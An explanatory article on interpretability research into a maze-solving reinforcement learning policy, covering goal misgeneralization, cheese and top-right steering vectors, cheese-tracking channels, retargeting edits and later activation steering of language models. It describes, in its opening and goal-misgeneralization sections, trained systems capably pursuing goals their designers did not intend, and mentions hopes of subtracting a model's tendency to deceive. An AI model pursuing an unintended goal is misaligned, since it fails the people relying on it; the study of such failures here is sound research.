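# Interpreting and steering a maze-solving policy network: the cheese vector, the cheese-tracking channels and shard theory

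## The maze, the trained network and the project that studied it

The maze-solving policy network is a neural network that moves a cartoon mouse through a maze. Like any policy network, it takes in an observation, here a picture of the maze, and gives a probability for each action the mouse could take next. It learned by reinforcement learning. Over millions of steps, it tried actions and received a numerical reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, and an algorithm adjusted the network to make rewarded behavior more likely. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else in a new maze, the mouse sometimes walks to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right.

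In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and several collaborators looked inside the network for an explanation. They were interested in shard theory, the view that training builds several separate influences on decisions ("shards"), each active in situations like those where it earned reward. They found that they could change where the mouse goes by editing numbers inside the network as it ran, without retraining it. The mouse is harmless, but a more capable system could also learn a goal its designers did not intend and pursue it with skill.

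### The mazes and the training

The mazes come from OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a set of 16 simple game environments. A program generates their levels at random, so an agent has to learn general skills rather than memorize a few layouts. In the maze game, the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and when a maze is smaller than the 25-by-25 game grid, walls fill the rest. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route joins any two open squares.

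In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a series of networks with the cheese restricted to the upper right, then tested them with the cheese anywhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the series as 15 networks, where network *n* was trained on mazes with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right *n* by *n* squares. Turner's team worked mainly on the network with *n* = 5.

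Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of +10 and ended the episode. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained both the policy, which gives the action probabilities, and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate predicted and less likely if worse, and it limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

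Langosco and colleagues also discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away counted about 90% as much as cheese within immediate reach. The behavior of a policy that only maximized this discounted reward would depend on how many steps the mouse was from the cheese, not on the straight-line distance through the walls.

### A capable mouse with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call the mouse's failure *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward function R earns little reward in an environment that differs from the training one, yet still acts capably and appears to be optimizing some other function R′. A mouse that bumped into walls or wandered back and forth would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability.

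Telling the two apart formally takes some way of deciding whether behavior is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first line gives the probability of the trajectory if an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights η. The second gives its probability if a "device" d produced it, where a device is a rule that maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, p_agt is larger than p_dev.

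Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted trajectories in a small grid world, where the sums are easy to compute. The calculated probability that a trajectory came from an agent was 0.9999 for those that went straight to the goal's old location and 0.07 for those that followed one memorized route and otherwise moved at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments, and for the maze networks the diagnosis is based on the mouse's observed behavior.

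This kind of failure can occur only if the training environment is varied enough to teach robust skills and some proxy is correlated with reward during training but not later. The thousands of different training mazes met the first condition, and the top-right corner met the second. With *n* = 1, the cheese was always in the corner square, so going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same behavior in training. The network learned to go to the corner, and when the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse walked past it.

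The *n* = 5 network is a more mixed case. A mouse that went to the corner and stopped there would often have missed the cheese by a few squares, so during training the network had to respond to the sight of the cheese to some extent. Langosco and colleagues found that networks trained with larger regions went to the cheese more often in testing, but they were somewhat surprised that location still influenced the networks until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues report that the *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. The *n* = 5 network gets the cheese in about 70% of the test mazes that force a choice, so it hardly fits the "low test reward" part of the definition except in the mazes where it misses the cheese.

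"The corner" is only roughly where the mouse goes when it doesn't go to the cheese. In some mazes it reaches neither. In the maze generated from seed 0, which the team constantly used as an example, it settles on the right-hand side, well below the top-right region. Mini trained a fresh copy of the *n* = 5 network, and its average reward rose quickly and levelled off at the maximum of 10, so too little training doesn't explain any of this behavior.

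In some test mazes, the cheese lies along the route to the top-right corner. The mouse can collect it on the way, so these mazes reveal little about its goals. In other mazes, the paths to the cheese and the corner start together and then split, so the mouse has to choose between them. The square where they split is called the *decision square*, and most of the team's measurements concern what the policy does there.

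### From picture to action

At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image of the entire maze. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. A researcher can therefore place the mouse on any free square and see what the policy would do there, even if the mouse would never have reached that square on its own.

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from image to action probabilities, and *activations* are the numbers it computes along the way. The network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a *channel*.

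The layers come in three groups called IMPALA blocks, after an earlier reinforcement learning system that used the design. Each block starts with a convolutional layer and a pooling step that halves the grid's height and width. Two residual blocks follow, each of which runs two more convolutional layers and adds their result to its input. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutional layers. After the third IMPALA block, the network flattens its grids into a list, passes the list through a fully connected layer, and computes the policy and the value estimate from the result.

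Turner's team made its edits about halfway through the network, just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. By then eight of the 15 convolutional layers have run, and two pooling steps have shrunk the grid from 64 by 64 to 16 by 16. The layer has 128 channels of that size, for a total of 32,768 activations.

Information at this point in the network is still local. A convolutional filter computes each activation from a small patch around the same position in the previous layer, so information about any part of the image spreads only a short distance per layer. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that first presented the results, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) point out that cheese in the top-left of the image can affect only the activations toward the top-left of a channel here. The first layer to connect all positions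 at once is the fully connected layer near the end. A channel can therefore be read as a blurry map of the maze, in which each cell of the 16-by-16 grid spans about one and a half squares of the 25-by-25 game grid.

Langosco and colleagues used the same architecture for every game they studied, so the network gives probabilities for 15 outputs, although the maze has only five actions: up, down, left, right and no move. Three outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven do nothing. To get the probability of an action, the team adds up the probabilities of the outputs that produce it.

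### Reading the policy as arrows

The mouse samples its actions from these probabilities, so a video of one run gives only a noisy picture of the policy. It also shows only the squares the mouse visited. Mini proposed a better visualization called the *vector field*, which is a drawing of the maze with an arrow on each free square showing which way the policy tends to move from there. Making one takes a forward pass for every free square.

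The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Suppose that on some square the network gives these probabilities:

| Right | Left | Up | Down | No move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The horizontal part is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The vertical part is 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04. The arrow is about 0.6 long and points right, tilted slightly downward.

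The arrows lose some information, because five probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in four independent ways, while an arrow has only a length and a direction. If a square has no visible arrow, the mouse might almost always stay put there, or it might be equally likely to go left and right. Turner and colleagues judged the arrows good enough for assessing the mouse's behavior by eye, and say they quickly dispelled some of the team's mistaken ideas about it. In experiments, subtracting the normal network's arrows from those of an edited network also shows where the edit changed the policy and in which direction.

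### The team and its publications

The project began in SERI MATS, a program in which newcomers to AI alignment research work with a mentor. Turner mentored Mini and Grietzer in the program's third round, MATS 3.0. Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, built much of the code infrastructure. The group called itself Team Shard, and *Team Shard Status Report* describes it as a "nebulous alignment research collective" that extended well beyond its official place in the program.

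*Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) is a series of four posts published in the spring of 2023 (TurnTrout is Turner's name on the forum). The first post, by Turner, Mini and Grietzer, described the network and asked readers to write down predictions before the results were published. Turner promised to publish the findings whether or not they supported his hunches.

Turner, Grietzer, Mini and MacDiarmid published the main post in March with David Udell, another independent researcher, who helped with the writing. It covered the first edits to the network's activations. On 31 March, Turner, Grietzer and Lisa Thiergart described a second edit, which draws the mouse toward the top-right corner. Grietzer and Turner published a statistical study of the mouse's choices on 20 April.

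The paper was posted on 12 October 2023 as a 46-page preprint with the same title as the main post. The preprint's record lists no journal or conference. Its authors are Mini, Grietzer, Mrinank Sharma, Austin Meek, MacDiarmid and Turner; Udell is not an author. Sharma, who had not worked on the posts, wrote most of the text, and Meek ran additional analyses. Most of the content comes from the posts, but the paper adds some new experiments, mainly measurements of how reliably the team could send the mouse to a chosen square.

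### The software

The shard theory team released its code as a library, *procgen-tools*, together with the notebooks for its experiments. To read or change a layer's activations, a programmer usually attaches a "hook," a small function that runs whenever the layer produces its output. The original code recreated some of the network's components on every forward pass, which left nothing permanent to attach a hook to. The team rewrote the model so that every component exists from the start and has a name. The weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained load into the rewritten version unchanged, so it is still the same network.

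The library can also parse a saved game state, move the cheese or alter the maze, and load the result back in. Mini used this to build a graphical maze editor, and Turner connected the editor to a display of the network's activations, so that moving the cheese with the mouse pointer immediately updated the channels on screen. Other functions draw vector fields and the differences between them.

In its notes on the code, the shard theory team describes *procgen-tools* as a work in progress meant to produce results quickly, and warns that it lacks tests and proper documentation. The packaged release is numbered 0.1. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a July 2023 student project from outside the team, still used the library to look for the channels responsible when this same network pursues the wrong goal.

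## Steering the network by adding and subtracting activation differences

For his team's first edit to the network, Turner proposed subtracting the difference between its activations on a maze with cheese and its activations on the same maze without cheese. When the team subtracted this difference every time the network ran, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time. Such a difference is called a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers compute from two forward passes and then add to, or subtract from, the activations of later passes to change the network's behavior.

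### The cheese vector

Making the cheese vector takes two pictures of one maze, both with the mouse on its starting square. One has cheese and the other doesn't. The team runs a forward pass on each, records the activations at the layer halfway through the network, and subtracts the no-cheese activations from the cheese activations. Mini and colleagues write this as

Activ_cheese(m, x_cheese) = Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m, ∅, x_start)

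where m is the layout of the walls, x_cheese is the position of the cheese, x_start is the mouse's starting square and ∅ means there is no cheese. To use the vector, they run the network with the mouse on any square x_agent and replace the activations at that layer with

Activ′(m, x_cheese, x_agent) = Activ(m, x_cheese, x_agent) + α · Activ_cheese(m, x_cheese)

The rest of the forward pass then continues as usual. The coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the edit, so α = −1 subtracts the vector once and α = +1 adds it once.

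In their blog post, Mini and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary network whose hidden layer has only two activations. Suppose they are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is then (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse later stands in the top-right corner and the activations there are (0, 0), subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the network computes its action probabilities from those numbers.

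When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector is equivalent to deleting the cheese, because cheese − (cheese − no cheese) = no cheese. But the team computes the vector only once per maze, with the mouse at the start, and subtracts the same vector when the mouse is on other squares, where the activations are different and the terms may not cancel. The size of the mismatch depends on how much the mouse's position changes the network's response to the cheese. Information has spread only a limited distance by this layer, so when the mouse and the cheese are far apart, that change should be small and the subtraction should produce activations close to those of a maze without cheese.

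The team measured the effect at the decision squares of the mazes from seeds 0 to 99. Subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of the action that leads toward the cheese. Any increases were tiny, such as 0.005 in one maze.

Any large disturbance to the network might make the mouse miss the cheese, so the team also added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. This made the policy somewhat incoherent, whereas the mouse still walked competently through the maze, usually toward the top right, when the cheese vector was subtracted. The effect therefore depends on the particular numbers in the vector. Tuning α made no appreciable difference.

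*Adding* the cheese vector barely changed the probabilities at the decision squares. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse was attracted to cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often.

### Does subtraction hide the cheese?

Grietzer proposed that the vector might affect the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular place in the picture. Subtracting the vector would then remove the evidence of cheese there. Adding it would not change the network's behavior, because it would only supply more evidence of cheese that the network already detects perfectly well.

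If this is right, a cheese vector should also work in a different maze if the cheese is in the same place. The vector from seed 0 has no effect in seed 3. It does make the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the walls are different but the cheese is in the same position as in seed 0. From looking at examples, Mini and colleagues found that a vector often transfers when the cheese is within two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically. That limit is consistent with the coarseness of the grid at this layer.

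A more direct test compares the unedited network's behavior in a maze without cheese with its behavior when the cheese is present and the cheese vector is subtracted. If subtraction only hides the cheese, the mouse should behave identically in both cases. Mini and colleagues found that it does in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to the effect of subtracting the vector, though "not the whole story."

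A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues suggested trying the same subtraction at different layers. Applied to the pixels of the image, it would erase the cheese, and the mouse would behave as if there were none. The commenter expected the subtraction to keep working at later layers for as long as the network is mainly decoding the image. The layer where it stops working would then be where the network has begun to plan its moves.

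The team already had some of the data for this test. Turner explains that they subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and chose the one where the result "seemed interesting," but he does not report how the effect changed from layer to layer. Even if the subtraction clearly stopped working at some layer, the result would be hard to interpret. The subtraction should start to fail wherever the activations depend jointly on the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and a network can combine the two positions without planning.

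The vector also helped interpret the network's internals. Grietzer looked through the channels it changes and found channel 55, whose positive activations track the cheese's location in the maze.

### The top-right vector

For a while, the cheese vector was the only steering vector the team had. Turner had failed to find others in January 2023, but a teammate pointed out that the maze network should have more than one if the method was as general as he hoped. Turner gave himself a day to find another. He sketched an idea in five minutes and estimated a 30% chance that his first attempt would work, which it did.

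The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the open squares of the maze reach closer to the extreme top-right corner of the picture. Turner therefore took an ordinary maze and made a copy with an open corridor leading to that corner. The corner had to be reachable, because an isolated empty square there did not have the same effect. He left the cheese where it was and the mouse at the start in both versions. Writing m for the original maze and m′ for the copy with the corridor, the top-right vector is

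Activ_top-right = Activ(m′, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start)

The order of subtraction here follows Appendix C.3 of the paper by Mini and colleagues. The formula in their main text has the opposite sign and also removes the cheese from the modified maze. The appendix agrees with Turner's description and fits the results better, because with the sign reversed, "adding the top-right vector" would be an edit that the team found had almost no effect.

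In seed 0, the unedited mouse stops well below the top-right corner, but adding the top-right vector makes it reach the corner. Across the same 100 mazes, adding each maze's vector raised the probability of moving toward the top right at the decision square. The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and it had none in seed 1.

Turner tried several strengths in seed 0, and the corner's pull on the mouse was adjustable only over a narrow range. At 0.5 the effect was minor, and at 1 the corner attracted the mouse strongly. Strengths of 5 and 10 added little, mainly making the mouse go up when it was in the right-most column. At 20 the policy broke down, and the mouse became much more likely to move down or left wherever it was.

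The vector also works outside the maze it came from. The vector from seed 0 sends the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28, the mouse does something more like "go up, then right" and doesn't quite reach the corner. A vector from the small maze of seed 1 draws the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze of seed 60.

Subtracting the top-right vector does not keep the mouse away from the corner. Turner had no explanation for this, or for why adding the cheese vector does nothing.

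Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy tracks a "priority" for going to the top-right corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises it. A more modest explanation is that adding the vector may have much the same effect as opening a corridor in the picture, just as subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as erasing the cheese. The two mazes differ only in a few wall squares, and information at this layer is still local, so the vector can be nonzero only around those squares. This would also explain why adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector both change little, since the cheese is already there and the corridor is already closed. The later argument over shard theory is partly about whether such edits change the mouse's goals or only the network's representation of the maze.

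Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The researchers were surprised that the vectors did not interfere with each other, although in their heading for this result they claim only that the vectors "sometimes" do not. The result is less surprising when the cheese is far from the corner, because the two vectors then change largely different parts of the grid.

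Turner saw promise in the combination because, if *n* vectors combined cleanly and each could be used or left out, there would be 2ⁿ ways to configure a network. With five settings for each vector (strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out), there would be 5ⁿ. The maze results don't support 5ⁿ, since each of the two known vectors works in only one direction.

Turner admitted he could explain little of this. The network is highly nonlinear and was never trained on activations altered this way. He would have expected information about the goal of reaching the corner to be mixed with information about where the walls are, so that a vector from one maze would not work in others.

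### The other maze networks

Everything so far concerns the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Turner avoided looking at results from the 14 other networks in the series so that he could test his predictions. He estimated an 80% chance that the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them.

He was too pessimistic, as the technique worked in every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese. The 1-by-1 network never does, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2-by-2 network rarely does, so its result was somewhat ambiguous. The effect was messier in the 14-by-14 network, where the mouse weakly avoided the cheese after the subtraction. Turner suspected that a smaller coefficient would have worked better there.

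The 6-by-6 network differed in that adding the cheese vector made the mouse seek cheese more in seed 0. This is evidence against any explanation that implies adding the vector can never have an effect, including the idea that the network already detects the cheese as well as it can.

Turner judged these results by looking at vector fields. The results show that the cheese vector works in more than one set of weights, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of system because all 15 networks share an architecture, a training algorithm and a game.

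### The algebraic value-editing conjecture

Turner hoped that the method would work in systems very different from the maze network. The March post proposed the *algebraic value-editing conjecture*, which holds that simple operations on activations can deeply modify many of the properties that matter for AI alignment, without retraining. For example, researchers would make a "niceness vector" for a language model by running it on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions and taking the difference between the activations. They would then add this vector to later forward passes. The most ambitious hope, which the post presented as unlikely but possible, was to subtract a model's tendency to deceive.

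Mini and colleagues recorded Turner's probabilities for a weaker claim, that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without gradient updates (the small weight adjustments by which networks normally learn). He started at 60%. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35% because several attempts to find other vectors for the maze network had failed. On 9 March he raised it to 65%, citing further results, including the top-right vector, and related work he had learned about. He added that whether the method would work "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question.

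The team turned to language models next. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a method called *Activation Addition*, which replaces the two mazes with two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate." A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. The method runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient *c*, and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt:

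h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two steering prompts, and h denotes the activations for the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normally continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed the continuation to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Turner and colleagues found that a vector made from the word "weddings" raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. Steering the larger model OPT away from toxic text lowered its average toxicity score only from 0.134 to 0.112 and made its writing less fluent. These results support the claim that adding activation differences can change what a language model writes, but changing its topic or tone is far from deeply modifying its values.

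Language models were steered with vectors before the March post. In May 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters steered a small version of GPT-2 in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find a vector for each sentence that made the model produce that sentence almost perfectly. To change the sentiment of new sentences, they averaged the vectors for positive sentences and for negative ones, and added the difference between the averages. With enough of this difference added, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty." Turner later wrote in a comment on the March post that he had first recorded his 60% estimate in January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors," but the 2022 paper came earlier. He was responding to the popularity of Golden Gate Claude, a version of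 Anthropic's language model whose activations were edited so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

The March post cites this work, so Turner's claim of priority is wrong as he worded it. His team added a way to get a steering vector directly from the activations on two inputs, without a search. Turner and colleagues draw the same distinction and note that another group independently developed a similar method for making a model's answers more truthful.

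Later research has found that steering vectors often work in language models but are unreliable. Many of the tests use the method from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a successor to Activation Addition that averages the difference over many pairs of examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven types of prompt for making the vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that success is partly predictable. Across six models and 38 datasets, steering worked better when the two sets of activations behind a vector were further apart relative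 to the spread within each set (a correlation of 0.76). Side effects are another problem for combining many vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three models and found that steering one often changes others. These effects are sometimes asymmetric, so strengthening behavior A may amplify B even though strengthening B suppresses A. Ordinary prompting also remains a strong alternative. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which varies the strength of the edit from token to token, compares well with prompting on some tests but does worse on complex instructions.

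## The channels that track the cheese, and redirecting the agent through them

The cheese vector changes many channels at once, so we can't tell from its success which of them the network uses to find the cheese. Grietzer had found one of these channels, channel 55, which has positive activations at the cheese's position and negative ones elsewhere. He set the whole channel to zero and compared vector fields in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues report that zeroing it made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese and didn't otherwise change its behavior.

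The effect may have been small because other channels carry similar information. Grietzer and Turner looked through all 128 channels at this layer and found eleven whose positive activations move with the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. If the cheese moves left, the patch of positive activations moves left in the grid. They picked these *cheese-tracking channels* by eye, so they could have missed channels that encode the cheese less visibly, for example through negative activations.

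Earlier layers may not single out the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected a network from the same series, also by eye. They saw first-layer channels that respond to walls, paths and corners. In a convolutional layer of the next IMPALA block, several channels responded to the area around the mouse, but none specifically to the cheese. They suggested that the network might have learned to ignore the cheese or might need deeper layers to identify it. Channel 55 is evidence that deeper layers do identify it, at least in the *n* = 5 network.

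### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel that moves with the cheese could also carry other information, such as where the nearby walls are. To check, Mini and colleagues used *resampling*, which replaces some of the network's activations in one maze with those it computes in another. They took the idea from causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about what the parts of a network compute. They hypothesized that the eleven channels depend only on where the cheese is in the picture, while the other 117 may depend on anything in the picture.

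If that is right, replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from a maze with completely different walls should not change the mouse's behavior, as long as the cheese is in the same place. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese were there.

In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, the arrows hardly change when the activations come from another maze with cheese in the same place. The mouse goes to the top right when the other maze has its cheese there, and usually does so even when that cheese is in the bottom right. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, because the mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right.

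The team then measured how often resampling changes the most likely action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, it changed the action 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The first figure could be well below 100% even if the hypothesis is right, because the new cheese position may require the same move as the old one, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner in either case. The 11% fits the hypothesis less well, since the hypothesis implies a figure near zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behavior through something other than the cheese's location.

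Another test covered every free square in the first 30 mazes. The team computed the action probabilities on each square with and without resampling and averaged the size of the change. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
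| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position in the source maze matters when resampling the cheese-tracking channels and makes almost no difference for the control channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But the result was weaker than Turner had expected. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the same place changed the policy more than resampling the control channels did. It should have changed almost nothing if the eleven channels depended only on the cheese's position.

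Mini and colleagues suggest that the cheese-tracking channels they picked have an unusually large influence on the policy. They compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while resampling channel 52 changed them by 0.06% in both cases. This larger influence helps explain why the figures for the cheese-tracking channels are higher than those for the controls, but not why 0.88% is so far from zero, because even a very influential channel should have no effect if the swap leaves its information unchanged.

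Another problem is that the measure counts every square equally. A full-size maze has 337 open squares, so if the policy completely reversed its choice at the decision square and changed nowhere else, the average would be at most about 0.3%. Many tiny changes in dead ends could produce the same average. A commenter on the post proposed giving more weight to the squares that the mouse tends to visit. The 200-maze test avoids the problem by looking only at decision squares, and it shows a much clearer difference.

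### Moving the mouse with one activation

Turner suspected that if he moved the positive activations in channel 55, the mouse would follow. To steer the mouse toward a chosen square, the team sets the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5 on every forward pass and leaves the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often walks to that part of the maze, even when it has to ignore the real cheese to do so. Mini and colleagues call this *retargeting*.

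Positive activations in channel 55 are normally around 0.6, so the value of +5.5, which the team tuned by hand in seed 0, is about nine times the usual strength. The edit shows that later layers can use a position in channel 55 to guide the mouse, but not how much they rely on that channel at normal strength. Grietzer's experiment with zeroing the channel suggests that they rely on it only a little.

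The negative activations seem to matter less. They are usually around −0.2 and have no obvious pattern. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, so its convolutions never receive them. They can still reach later layers because the block adds its original input to its result. When the team set the whole channel to −0.2 except for one large positive value at the target, retargeting worked about as well as before. The mouse also became slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement removed the positive activations there.

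Among the other cheese-tracking channels, editing channel 88 has a similar effect to editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

Setting one activation in all eleven channels to +1.0 also retargets the mouse. With single-channel edits, the mouse walks competently to the new target. Mini and colleagues point out that these edits could easily have failed. If the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top right was, contradictory positions in channels 55 and 88 might have left the mouse unable to navigate. Readers of the post disputed whether the edit changes the mouse's motivation or only its belief about where the cheese is.

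Retargeting doesn't always work. The team posted results for the first three mazes it generated at random, and the mouse barely responded in one of them (seed 45874). When a commenter asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed, without calculating the rates, that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

### How often the edits succeed

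For the paper, Mini and colleagues measured retargeting in the first 100 mazes with a quantity they call the *normalized path probability*. If the shortest path from the starting square s₀ to the target sₜ takes t steps, and the correct action on square sᵢ is aᵢ, the normalized path probability under a policy π is

P_path(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse walks to the target without a wrong move or pause. This probability shrinks as the path gets longer, so the team takes the t-th root to make near and distant targets comparable. The result is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. For example, if the three correct moves to a target have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.405, and its cube root is about 0.74.

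The team removed the cheese from each maze to reduce noise, tried every open square as a target, and averaged the results. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These numbers can seem more impressive than they are because they are averages per step. With a geometric mean of 0.647, the mouse would have only a 1.3% chance of walking directly to a target ten steps away (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Editing all the channels raises the mean only to 0.695, but that would double the chance to 2.6%. The mouse's chance of eventually reaching the target is higher, because it can pause or take a wrong turn and then recover.

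The normalized path probability can also be high when the mouse rarely reaches the target. Suppose the target is one step off the mouse's usual route to the top right. If the mouse makes each of the ten moves along the route with probability 0.95, then turns toward the target with probability 0.1, the normalized path probability is still 0.77, although the mouse nearly always walks past. Comparing the value with that of the unedited network is more informative. The team made this comparison because targets far from the route to the top-right corner tend to have low values even without an edit. The edits raised the average normalized path probability at every distance from that route.

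Success still drops quickly away from that route. When the team edited the seven channels it judged most effective, the average was about 0.9 for targets on the route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it. The mouse already tends to walk toward the top right, so reaching a target on the way takes little change in its behavior. For a target on a side branch, the edit has to overcome that tendency at the fork and then keep the mouse going in a direction it would normally avoid. The retargeted mouse also ignores some targets, much as the ordinary mouse ignores some cheese.

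Retargeting also gets harder as mazes get larger. This corrects an early impression from the March post, in which one large maze seemed to allow more control.

None of the edits redirected the agent as well as putting real cheese on the target square. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find, which is plausible because they searched one layer by eye. But the edits also imitate cheese crudely, and this could explain some of the gap. They raise a single activation per channel, while real cheese produces a pattern of activations. A fairer comparison would replace all eleven channels with their activations from a maze with cheese at the target, then measure the same path probabilities.

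### From a position to a direction

The cheese-tracking channels represent where the cheese is, but the network has to output a move. The July 2023 student project that used the team's library studied this later stage, in the last convolutional layer. The student made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The activations in channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the route went up and 1.9 when it went right.

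When the cheese was in the top-right 5-by-5 region, as in training, a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. The student then collected decision squares with sums above 30 in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually led it away from the cheese. The pattern was the same for channel 73 and moves to the right. When that channel was highly active at a decision square and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 33% of the time.

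To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the student set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the unedited network. In 15.7% of the mazes, only the edited network found the cheese, and in 3.5%, only the unedited one did.

The experiment is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward. It is weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization, because weakening *any* tendency to go up should help a mouse that starts in the bottom left and needs to reach the bottom right. The student acknowledged that the main question of why channels that point to the cheese in training-like mazes point to the top right in others was still open. Nobody has traced how the position in channel 55 becomes a direction in channel 121. The information is also spread across many channels,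 since the mouse in one test maze would still have gone to the cheese after the student zeroed 16 important channels at once.

### Agents with more than one thing to find

The cheese is the only object worth finding in the maze, which might be why the network can devote channels to it. A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, trained on another Procgen game called Heist. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The student looked for channels that track each object.

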